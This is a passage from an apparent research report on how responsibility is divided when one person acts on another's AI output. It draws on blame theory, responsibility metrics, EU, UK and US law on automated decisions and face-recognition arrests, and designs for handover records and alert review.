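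A third view is that the police force is responsible, because it designed the handover. If its procedure allows two-word emails, another analyst and detective could easily make the same mistake. The force can also change the procedure and compensate the man, which its employees probably can't.

Thompson accepts that organisations should face penalties, but objects to blaming only them, because doing so either makes all their members equally guilty or excuses them all, including any who were careless. He criticises the 9/11 Commission for declining to judge individual officials, because officials could then learn less from its report about how to act in future. He proposes making particular people responsible for monitoring an organisation's procedures and correcting faults in them, so that it is clear whom to blame if they fail to do so. These people need to be independent and well informed,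 which is difficult because the people who know a unit best often have friends in it.

There may also be no designer to hold responsible. For example, two neighbouring police departments can start sharing search results because two detectives know each other. Adensamer and colleagues call it a "responsibility vacuum" when so many parties inside and outside an organisation are involved that nobody has settled who is responsible for a decision.

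The remaining view is that responsibility is shared, and each person answers for what they could have known and changed. The analyst answers for leaving out the scores, the detective for not asking about them or checking an alibi, and the head of the unit for a procedure that let this happen. One person's fault need not reduce another's, so the analyst would still be at fault for the email even if the detective was careless.

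This view could reward people for staying ignorant, since a detective who never asks about the scores knows less and so might seem less responsible. Thompson's rule about negligence deals with this, because she could have asked. It is harder to answer his point that individual faults, even added together, can be much smaller than the harm. A man might lose his job and home because three people each made a minor mistake. In that case it seems right for the organisation to compensate him fully, even though no one in it deserves severe punishment.

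Sharing responsibility can also leave nobody feeling responsible. Chiodo and colleagues warn that the people using a machine may defer to it while its designers rely on those people to keep it safe. An analyst and a detective can similarly defer to each other. The best protection is to assign duties beforehand. Porter and colleagues suggest that a duty should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. A detective who receives only a name cannot check the match, but can usually find out where the suspect was that day.

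With that condition, the shared view is the most convincing of the four. It explains why the detective is to blame for skipping an easy check but not for failing to notice scores that nobody would show her.

According to Chiodo and colleagues, the more a person and a machine go back and forth, the easier it is to see what went into the result, but the harder it is to tell which step caused a failure. A long discussion between an analyst and a detective could have the same effect, making the shared view hard to apply. But to judge whether either was careless, we mainly need a record of what each knew, not an exact measure of their influence.

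### Measuring a person's contribution

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer of Tel Aviv University have nevertheless tried to measure that influence. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define causal responsibility as a person's actual contribution to outcomes, as opposed to the duties in her job description. In the simplest case, a system gives a yes/no output, *Y*, and a person then takes a yes/no action, *X*. Their measure is:

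responsibility = *H*(*X*|*Y*) ÷ *H*(*X*)

*H*(*X*) is the entropy of the person's action, which measures how uncertain we are about her action before we know the output. *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the output. The score is 0 if the output completely determines her action, and 1 if her action is independent of the output.

Suppose a system flags half of all cases, and a person follows it 95% of the time, whichever way it points. Half of her own decisions will then be "yes", so *H*(*X*) is 1 bit, the most uncertainty a yes/no choice can have. Once we know the output, the remaining uncertainty is:

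−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.070 + 0.216 = 0.286

Her score is therefore about 0.29. If she followed the system 80% of the time it would be 0.72, and at 99% it would be 0.08. (In Douer and Meyer (2019), *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, the expanded version of the formula contains a slip. It subtracts *H*(*X*) from the joint entropy of *X* and *Y* where it should subtract *H*(*Y*). Both are 1 here, so the answer is the same.)

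Douer and Meyer's measure covers one person using one system, but the same arithmetic works for a handover. Suppose the program flags half of all cases, the analyst follows the program 90% of the time, and the detective, who sees only the analyst's message, follows it 95% of the time. Knowing the program's output leaves 0.58 of the uncertainty about what the detective will do, and knowing the analyst's message leaves 0.29. The detective formally makes every decision, but by this measure the program accounts for about 0.42 of it, the analyst for 0.30 and the detective for 0.29 (the sum exceeds 1 because of rounding).

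This helps explain why Douer and Meyer think it can be misleading to promise that a human will stay "in the loop". But a low score does not show that the detective is blameless. Imagine two detectives who each follow a system 95% of the time. The first checks every output against independent evidence and departs from the system only when it is wrong, which happens in 5% of cases. The second checks nothing and departs at random. Both score 0.29, although the first catches every error and the second almost none. A detective who always did the opposite of what the system suggested would score 0.

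The score is also an average over many future cases, and Douer and Meyer intended it mainly for comparing designs. For judging a single event, they mention an older measure of whether a person's action made the difference. It gives each person a score of 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things, mainly other people's actions, that would have to change before that person's action became decisive. If the arrest needed both the analyst's email and the detective's request for a warrant, *N* is 0 for both, and each scores 1. If three officers responded to the same alert and any one of them could have stopped the man alone, each scores 1/3. So the same detective can contribute little on average and still have been decisive in the one case that went wrong.

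A high responsibility score is not necessarily good either. In one of Douer and Meyer's experiments, 60 students played factory inspectors and judged whether items were defective, with help from a more accurate or a less accurate system. Students who were poor at the task should have left nearly everything to the more accurate system, which would have given them a score of 12%. They scored 46% because they relied more on their own judgement, and their decisions were worse than the system's would have been alone.

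### Whom people blame

In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) ran three studies with 1,153 participants, who judged how much to blame an AI system, its developers and its users for harmful decisions. Participants placed a high level of blame on both developers and users, blaming developers more when the decision seemed unfair and users more when it seemed harmful. How much they blamed the AI depended mostly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all.

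Simple explanations from the AI did not change how much participants blamed anyone. But when an explanation was openly discriminatory, for example because it cited race, participants blamed the developers and users more. Explaining a system's decision may therefore expose a fault without making it clearer who is responsible for it.

The results suggest that ordinary people are comfortable with sharing responsibility. However, Lima and colleagues asked about "users" as one group, so they did not test whether people would blame the analyst or the detective. An experiment could easily test this by describing the same wrongful arrest to every participant and varying only what the analyst's email said.

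People may also find it convenient to have a machine to blame. Adensamer and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl in which decision makers could shift blame for bad outcomes more easily when they had delegated the task to a machine than to a person. A detective who says "the computer identified him" may therefore get more sympathy than one who says "my colleague identified him", even though a colleague chose the name in both cases.

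### Workers who explain a system's decisions

Some employees have to answer for decisions they had no power to change. For *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026), researchers interviewed 16 American workers in health care, finance and management who regularly used AI systems. The five finance workers used software that approved or refused loans, and had to explain its decisions to customers. One said of rejected customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me."

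Staff often had little to tell customers. One loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan, and all he could do was apologise. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt because of medical bills or a natural disaster. The managers thought the software had not taken proper account of these causes, but they had few ways to add the information or change the result.

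Lee and colleagues call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry". The bank had moved the decision to the software but left its employees to defend it. They needed reasons they could pass on to the customer, and a way to send a doubtful case to someone who could change the decision. A better handover would not have been enough, because the employees saw the output first-hand.

The management workers formally had more freedom, but a recruiting director said his team usually accepted the AI's recommendation, and that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". If employees must explain themselves only when they disagree with the AI, they have a reason to agree even when they have doubts. A manager could reduce that pressure by occasionally asking employees why they agreed.

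Sixteen interviews can't show how common these problems are. Each type of AI system also came from a different sector, so some of the contrasts may be due more to differences between banks and hospitals than to the software. Still, the finance workers' position is a clear objection to holding whoever delivers a decision responsible for it.

### Which people inside the deployer?

Companies that sell AI often say that their customers should oversee how it is used. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a policy paper from the software industry group BSA, argues that responsibilities should match what each company knows and can do. It says the deployer is generally best placed to understand how a system is being used, build in human oversight, review the outputs and receive complaints. This division benefits the software industry, but much of it is sensible. A developer in another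 country can't know that an analyst in Ohio has cropped a photograph badly. However, BSA admits that deployers typically lack direct insight into how a system was trained, so there are some faults they can't be expected to find.

BSA treats the deployer as a single company, so its list leaves it unclear who should do each job. In a police force, the analyst can review the full output, but the detective knows more about the circumstances that could make it wrong. Senior officers decide how much oversight to have, and complaints may go to an office that doesn't know the imaging unit exists. Each could assume that "the deployer" means one of the others.

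Adensamer and colleagues developed a digital tool called VerA to find such gaps before an organisation introduces a system. The organisation answers questions about who will use the system, who must deal with its mistakes, who can stop it and who can correct its data. VerA then flags any task that nobody is responsible for, and anyone who is responsible for a problem but has no authority to fix it. It would flag the bank employees if their managers answered honestly. The COVID-19 pandemic prevented the researchers from testing VerA in real organisations, so it is unclear whether managers would act on its results.

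A tool like this also works best inside one organisation. BSA describes a deployer as a company that uses an AI tool. If one police department searches for a face and another makes the arrest, only the one that ran the search clearly fits that description, and the one that made the arrest might not count as a deployer at all.

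## How does the law divide duties and liability between the two groups?

A credit agency can say that the lender made the decision, and the lender can say that it only followed the agency's score. The leading European judgment on this problem is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the agency involved. It was decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law national courts must follow.

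### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay loans by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors behind the score and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

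Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The outcome depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company makes such a decision, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

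The Wiesbaden court considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. If an employee approved each refusal, the lender might also fall outside Article 22, since it could say that its decisions were not solely automated. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* raises the possibility that, on this view, neither company made the kind of decision Article 22 covers.

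The CJEU avoided that result by holding that the word "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of the score itself. SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, so no person took part in it. The score also affected people significantly, because banks almost always refused loans to people with low scores. In the passage Law360 quotes, the court warned that companies could circumvent Article 22 if the score counted only as a "preparatory act".

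A credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score and another company "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 of the GDPR then fall on the agency and not just the lender. Judge Lin similarly worried in *Mobley v. Workday* that nobody might be liable if the law applied only to employers.

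The CJEU did not decide whether SCHUFA had broken the law. According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German exemption allows this kind of scoring. The Wiesbaden court had already noticed a difficulty with the exemption, because the German statute regulates the *use* of a credit score, mostly by lenders, and has no rule on producing one.

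The phrase "draws strongly" also makes an agency's legal position depend on how lenders use its scores, which the agency may not know. Suppose two lenders buy the same scores. The first refuses 97 of every 100 people with a low score, while the second looks at their payslips and refuses 60. The agency has probably made automated decisions about the first lender's applicants, but perhaps not about the second's. Even the refusal rate would be imperfect evidence of how much a lender relies on the scores. The Dane County judge usually agreed with risk assessments without seeing them, so a lender could also agree with most scores without relying on them much.

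The ruling should also matter to recruitment agencies if employers interview only the applicants an agency's software has picked. The invented police case is different, partly because the GDPR doesn't cover criminal investigations. A separate EU directive has a similar rule for police, but in the invented case the analyst had picked one face out of twenty, so a person had already intervened before the detective heard anything. SCHUFA best fits cases where software sends its result straight to another organisation.

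Constantino (2025), in *Accountable AI*, describes an earlier Dutch case with a similar structure. A government system called SyRI combined records on people's work, taxes, housing, fines and benefits, and sent the authorities risk reports on people who might be committing welfare fraud. A court in The Hague stopped its use in 2020. The court held that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life even before anyone acted on it, although the government had argued that the reports only showed officials where to look.

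The GDPR makes each company liable for all the damage if both took part in the same processing and both bear some responsibility. The company that pays can then recover a share from the other. This helps an affected person, who doesn't have to work out which company was more at fault. It is less clear whether calculating a score and using it count as "the same processing", and an agency would have reason to argue that they do not.

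### Explaining the score

SCHUFA established that an agency can owe people an explanation, but it did not settle how much the agency has to explain, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out. That question came up in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month.

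An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained the score well enough. The company had told CK little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The ruling became final, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce it, and CK sued again. An expert appointed by the Vienna administrative court wanted the company to disclose the data it had used, the formula, the value it gave CK on each factor and the ranges within which people got the same value. He also wanted a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

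The CJEU required less than this. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed if she had lived at the same address for another two years. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about the judgment, adds that the explanation must enable her to challenge the decision as well as understand it.

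CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that a company claiming trade secrets can still be required to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. This is a sensible compromise because a judge can test whether the explanation matches the formula, which the customer could hardly do from a description alone.

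The right to an explanation belongs to CK, and she can use it only after the phone company refuses her. Dun & Bradstreet does not have to give the company's employees the same explanation, so CK could end up knowing more about the score than the employee who acted on it.

### The EU AI Act

The GDPR regulates what organisations do with personal data. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates how companies design AI systems and how organisations run them. Its most relevant duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used for face identification, hiring, credit scoring and public benefits.

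Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Several bans have applied since February 2025. One forbids predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, although software may support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts. Another forbids police to use live face recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions. Even where an exception applies, police may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect solely because of a match. Because this rule governs the decision, it binds the officer who acts, even if someone else was watching the screen.

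Article 2 extends the Act to providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it. The Act therefore covers a recruitment agency in New York that uses AI to rank applicants for a Paris employer. The article refers to the use of outputs in order to reach companies that run the software abroad. It does not make the employer a deployer or place any duty on the people who receive the results.

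Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a deployer by its use of an AI system, which may exclude a police force that only asks a neighbouring force to run a search and send back a name. A court could decide that commissioning a search counts as using the system, but it would have to read the definition even more broadly to cover an employer who receives a shortlist without knowing that software produced it.

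Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. These people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions particularly for systems that inform human decisions. But the provider has to do this only for the people the deployer assigns to oversee the system. If that is the analyst, a warning on the analyst's screen satisfies the article even if the detective never sees it.

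On one reading, Article 14 binds only developers. Constantino argues that it has to work together with the deployer's duties, because a system that people can oversee is no use unless somebody oversees it. That seems right, but Constantino's argument covers two parties, the developer and the deployer, and an output user in another organisation is a third.

For face identification and other remote biometric systems, Article 14 also bars the deployer from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. According to the Act's preamble, they can come from different organisations and one can be the person operating the system, so the two could be an analyst and a detective.

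The two-person rule is the closest the Act comes to regulating a handover, but it doesn't require the two checks to use different evidence. A detective who only looked at the same photographs as the analyst would apparently satisfy Article 14, although her check would add little. EU or national law can also exempt the police from the rule where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, and policing is the setting where a mistake is most likely to put someone in jail.

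Under **Article 26**, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant. The duty on input data would cover a badly chosen photograph. When police search recorded footage for a suspect, they may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the result, which again protects the suspect from a detective who relies on the match alone.

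Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which is rather short. More than six months passed between the day Fargo police sent the Lipps case to the prosecutor and the day her lawyer presented evidence in her favour. If the Act had applied in North Dakota, the deployer could lawfully have deleted the log of the search by then.

Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when "the deployer" took the decision on the basis of a high-risk system's output. If an agency runs the system and a lender refuses the loan, the agency is a deployer but did not take the decision in the everyday sense, while the lender, which did, may not be a deployer. The CJEU closed a very similar gap in SCHUFA. A court could close this one in the same way, though the GDPR's own right to an explanation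 will often make that unnecessary. People probably cannot use Article 86 before December 2027, because lawmakers postponed the classification of high-risk systems on which it depends, although they did not postpone Article 86 by name.

### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules that took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling led to the decision.

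Organisations now have more freedom to make solely automated decisions. If a decision is significant, they must tell the person affected about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data such as health records.

Under the ICO's guidance on AI, a human reviewer needs the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation, and should not apply it routinely. The reviewer should also weigh the recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. A bank employee who receives only a score can hardly consider the input data. The guidance therefore gives organisations a reason to pass on more information, because the more they leave out, the harder it becomes to say that the reviewer was meaningfully involved.

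As with California's privacy rules on hiring, it is unclear whether a recruiter who understands the software and a manager who has the authority could together meet this standard. Ministers could settle this by regulation, because the Act lets them specify what counts as meaningful involvement.

UK courts may take SCHUFA into account but need not follow it. If they don't follow it, and a lender's employee gives each file some real thought, the rules on automated decisions might not apply to any part of the process, including the score that decided most of the cases.

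### When an American officer relies on someone else

In the United States, the law on police acting on another department's information is much older than face recognition. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), police in St. Bernard, Ohio, had information that Thomas Hensley had driven the getaway car in a robbery. They sent a flyer to other departments, and officers in Covington, Kentucky, stopped him because of it. The Supreme Court held that the Covington officers did not need to know the evidence against him. The stop was lawful because the St. Bernard police had reasonable suspicion when they issued the flyer, and because the stop went no further than they could have gone themselves.

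The rule works against the police when the sender has too little evidence. A stop based on an unjustified flyer violates the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures, even if the officers who made the stop behaved sensibly. The Supreme Court had said something similar about arrests in *Whiteley v. Warden* (1971). An imaging unit with one weak candidate therefore cannot give a detective grounds for an arrest by calling that candidate a match. A court can examine what the analyst knew, even if little of it reached the detective.

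In *Hensley*, though, the Supreme Court noted that officers who relied on a bad flyer might still have a good-faith defence if sued. A stop or arrest can therefore be unlawful without the officer being personally liable.

Two later cases concern records that were wrong. In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), a Phoenix officer stopped Isaac Evans for driving the wrong way down a one-way street, and the computer in the patrol car showed a warrant for his arrest. A court had cancelled the warrant 17 days earlier, but the record still listed it, apparently because of a court clerk's mistake. Officers arrested Evans and found marijuana, which the Supreme Court let prosecutors use as evidence. Courts exclude illegally obtained evidence mainly to deter police misconduct, and excluding the marijuana was unlikely to make court clerks more careful.

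In *Herring v. United States* (2009), the mistake came from another police agency. An investigator in Coffee County, Alabama, had a clerk ask neighbouring Dale County whether there was a warrant for Bennie Herring. Dale County's database showed one, so the investigator arrested him and found drugs and a gun. Within about fifteen minutes, the Dale County clerk called back to say that a court had recalled the warrant five months earlier. The Supreme Court again allowed the evidence, by five votes to four, because the error was isolated negligence removed from the arrest. It said the result could differ if the police conduct had been deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent, or in some cases if the negligence was recurring or systemic.

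A false face match is only weakly comparable to a stale warrant, although a police force could argue that in both cases an officer trusted a computer that turned out to be wrong. A warrant record shows that a judge has already found grounds for an arrest, while a face search only produces a lead to investigate. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor also warned in *Evans* that police could not reasonably rely on a record system that had no means of ensuring its accuracy and routinely led to false arrests. It would be hard to call a bad match an isolated error if the department had already seen several and changed nothing.

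A Cleveland case is closer to *Herring* because one agency ran the search and another used the result. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*, police investigating a murder saw a man on neighbourhood cameras who they thought looked like the killer. They took the footage to a fusion center, an intelligence unit that several agencies share. The center's Clearview search returned eight photographs, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert, and the police used the results to seek a warrant to search his home. Even a correct match would only have identified the man on the neighbourhood cameras, and the police were still relying on their own comparison to link him to the murder.

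The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers argued in its April 2026 *Ohio v. Tolbert* brief that the judge was right to suppress the evidence from the search. It blamed the detective for making false statements in the warrant application, either deliberately or recklessly. The organisation takes the defendant's side, but its argument fits *Herring* well. Although an officer may be able to rely on someone else's honest mistake, he is responsible for how he describes it to a judge.

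### Osorio v. Kilmer

Rules on excluding evidence do not help someone like Angela Lipps, because police found nothing to exclude. An innocent person has to sue. American officers can then claim qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. Cities have no such immunity, but they are liable only for their own policies, customs or failures to train.

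On 6 November 2026, a federal judge in the Eastern District of Kentucky ruled on how immunity applies in a wrongful-arrest suit over a face recognition match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Alain Vizcay Osorio was jailed on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

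Osorio alleges that Kilmer relied on face recognition alone. He also says that under the Florence police department's own policy, a match is a lead and cannot establish a suspect's identity. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. He wrote that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone committed a crime, and held that Kilmer does not have qualified immunity at this stage. Kilmer's warrant would normally help him, but Meredith saw "good reason" to think that no judge would have issued it if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio.

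Kilmer both ran the search and pursued the arrest, so the handover was from him to the judge who signed the warrant, rather than from an analyst to a detective. The judge was an output user who did not know how Kilmer had found his suspect. Under Meredith's reasoning, a person who passes on an AI output is answerable for leaving out where it came from, at least when the recipient is a judge and the omission affects the decision.

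Under this reasoning, plaintiffs also do not need an earlier judgment about face recognition. The lack of such a judgment often defeats lawsuits about new technology, and if one were required here, the first people harmed by face recognition would always lose. Officers have known for decades that they need probable cause and must not mislead a judge about it, and both rules apply whatever software is involved.

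This is an early ruling by one trial court, and judges elsewhere can disagree with it. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so Meredith did not find that Kilmer relied on the match alone. Kilmer can still dispute the facts, and officers can usually appeal at once when a court denies them immunity.

*Osorio* also does not settle the harder case, in which an analyst overstates a match and the detective honestly believes him. The detective may have a good-faith defence under *Hensley*, and the analyst can say that he never arrested anyone or applied for a warrant. Robert Dillon's lawsuit could test this, because his *First Amended Complaint* names both the officer who investigated him and the sergeant who ran the search, along with the city of Jacksonville Beach and the sheriff.

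### Who owes what

| Law | Duties of whoever runs the system | Duties of whoever acts on the output | What the affected person can seek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR after SCHUFA | A scoring agency needs a legal basis for automated decisions and must explain scores that others draw strongly on | The same duties, if its own decision is solely automated | An explanation, compensation and often a human review |
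| EU AI Act, now | Police may not use live face recognition in public outside the exceptions | Police may not take an adverse legal decision solely on a live match | A complaint to a regulator |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Deployers must assign trained overseers, check inputs they control and keep logs | The same duties, but only if the output user's organisation is also a deployer | An explanation from a deployer that made the decision |
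| UK data protection law | No separate duty to explain a score unless producing it counts as a decision | Safeguards for significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision |
| US Fourth Amendment | A police unit that asks others to act must have enough evidence itself | An officer may rely on colleagues in good faith but must not mislead a judge | Exclusion of evidence in some cases, and damages if immunity does not apply |

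None of the rules in the table gives the output user a right to see what the system user saw. The explanations required by European law go to the affected person, and the AI Act's instructions go to the deployer. The FDA's test for medical software doesn't give the output user this right either. A detective can ask for the list of candidates, but the rules in *Hensley* and *Herring* do not require an analyst to send it before the arrest.

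Rights to an explanation or damages also do little for people who don't know that AI was involved. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, writes that no nationwide standard requires police to disclose a face search. Officers sometimes say only that they identified a suspect through "investigative means", and courts have refused defendants' requests for more information as too speculative.

Some courts have been more willing to help defendants. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), police in New Jersey sent footage of a robbery to the New York Police Department, which returned a "possible match". A New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defendant information about the facial recognition program and how the search was done, but this defendant already knew that there had been a search.

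Vagle argues in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* that police can use AI to avoid accountability, consciously or not, because AI makes it harder to understand how a mistake happened. This is harder still when one group runs the system and hands the output to another. Vagle's own account of the Lipps case mistakenly attributes the admission of errors to the West Fargo police, who ran the search, rather than to Fargo's police chief.

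## Which arrangements help the people who act to check what they receive?

A detective has no legal right to see the analyst's list of candidates, but her police force could decide to show it to her. Police forces, hospitals and employers can also change who receives an alert, what evidence they require before anyone acts, and who has to make a judgement first. Most research on such measures involved people who saw a system directly, so we often have to infer how well the measures would work for output users.

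### What a person needs in order to oversee a system

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. On their account, a person can do this reliably if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can change what the system does or what happens as a result.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough to recognise a risk and to see which action would reduce it.
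- Self-control: she can choose that action and carry it out, which may be beyond someone whose mind has wandered after hours of uneventful watching.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk.

They argue that the first three conditions are enough to make someone morally responsible. An organisation that leaves one out may therefore have an overseer who does the job poorly and cannot fairly be blamed for it.

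The detective in the invented police case has causal power, because she can decline to make the arrest. She lacks epistemic access, because she received only a name, a photograph and two words. The analyst has epistemic access but lacks causal power. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) breaks the knowledge an overseer needs into three parts: the information has to be available, the overseer has to notice it, and she has to interpret it correctly. Sending the detective all twenty scores would make them available, but she would still not know what a score of 93% means.

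Gaube and colleagues add that a person needs a workable way to intervene, which depends on her authority, her skill, and the time and cost involved. An emergency physician may have full authority to disregard a sepsis warning but only a few minutes to decide.

### Approving a decision and correcting it from outside

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two roles a person can have. A "gate" is someone whose contribution the process needs before anything can happen. A "switch" is someone outside the process who can stop or change it, although it runs without her. A manager is a gate if a program acts only when she approves, and a switch if it acts unless she vetoes it within a minute.

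In Baum and Laux's view, only a switch can be an overseer, and only if she has the preparation and the means to intervene. A gate, someone who has to approve every case, is part of the process, and giving that approval does not make her an overseer.

The analyst and the detective are both gates, since no name leaves the imaging unit without his approval and no arrest happens without hers. Their police force could truthfully say that two people approve every arrest, even if nobody oversees the face search. The detective can't oversee the search because she never sees it. A supervisor could, for example by reviewing a sample of searches each month or by setting a minimum picture quality in advance. The monthly review would come too late for anyone already in custody, but it could improve later searches.

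Baum and Laux's distinction also helps explain the false gun alert at Kenwood High School. In principle, the safety staff were a gate, because they were supposed to notify the police only after validating an alert. But the principal also received the alert and could ask for help without them. On that route they were only a switch, and their cancellation never reached the precinct.

The distinction does not measure how well each arrangement protects the suspect. A detective who looks for an alibi before every arrest counts only as a gate, but she probably does more good than a monthly audit.

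### A record that travels with the output

A handover record lists the inputs, the confidence of the result, the known error rates and who has checked the result. It is meant to stop a weak result from looking stronger as it passes from person to person.

One detailed example comes from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for allegedly stealing watches, after a face search picked him out, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). He sued, and the city settled in June 2024. The settlement, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), includes a form that an analyst must complete before giving an investigator a name. The form shows the original picture beside the version the analyst searched with, and gives the number of faces the search returned.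 The analyst must also disclose anything about the picture that makes the result less reliable, such as poor light. A second examiner and a supervisor sign the form, and the investigator must attach it to any request for a warrant.

The form also records how many other photographs of the same person the database holds. If it holds several and the program lists only one, that is a warning sign, which a detective who receives only the name cannot see. Suppose, with invented figures, that the database holds five photographs each of the culprit and a lookalike, and that the program lists any given photograph of the culprit 60% of the time and any given photograph of the lookalike 10% of the time. When at least one of the culprit's photographs appears, it will be the only one in about 8% of cases, compared with about 80% for the lookalike. This calculation treats the five photographs as independent,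 which exaggerates the contrast, because pictures of one person tend to resemble each other.

The form has no space for similarity scores. This omission may do little harm, since randomly assigned scores swayed participants in Kukucka and colleagues' experiment. Recipients would benefit more from knowing how often leads of similar quality were correct, but an imaging unit can work this out only if someone tells it how its cases ended.

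Knowing an AI adviser's accuracy helped people in the game-show experiment, but extra material can also mislead. In an experiment with 220 clinicians, participants chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a paper on human oversight by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. A record should therefore contain facts that could count against the result, not just reasons to believe it.

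Completing the record takes time, and people may stop reading it. All three pages of Detroit's form carry the same warning that a match is not a positive identification, and an investigator who has read it twenty times will probably skip it.

### One gate for alerts

At Kenwood, fifteen people received an alert that only a few needed to review. If each recipient has a 1% chance of missing the cancellation and acting on the alert, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is about 3% with three recipients and about 14% with fifteen.

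A single gate prevents this by holding the alert until a trained person has validated it. The delay can be short: three staff reviewed and cancelled the Kenwood alert within about two minutes. Duke's nurses filled a similar role for sepsis warnings, though this sometimes reduced the warning time. The main danger is that the only reviewer may be away from the screen during a real shooting, or may wrongly cancel the alert, and nobody else would know to object.

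A cancellation also has to reach everyone the alert reached. Software can notify the original fifteen recipients, but not a precinct that someone phoned at a recipient's request. A school could require anyone who wants to pass on an alert to call the safety department first, though this would add some seconds to the response in a real emergency. At Kenwood, such a call at 7:17 would have revealed that the alert had been canceled eleven minutes earlier.

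### A rule requiring corroboration

Under Detroit's first face recognition policy, from 2019, a match was only a lead and could never be the sole basis for an arrest. Analysts had to verify each match and get a supervisor's approval. BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet, reports that police still misidentified Porcha Woodruff in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant.

Police could too easily satisfy a rule of this kind by using a photo lineup as the second piece of evidence. In Williams's case, the witness was a shop employee who had not been there during the theft and had only watched the security footage. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, represented Williams, and its *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls this "a rigged lineup" because a computer has already chosen the suspect for looking like the culprit.

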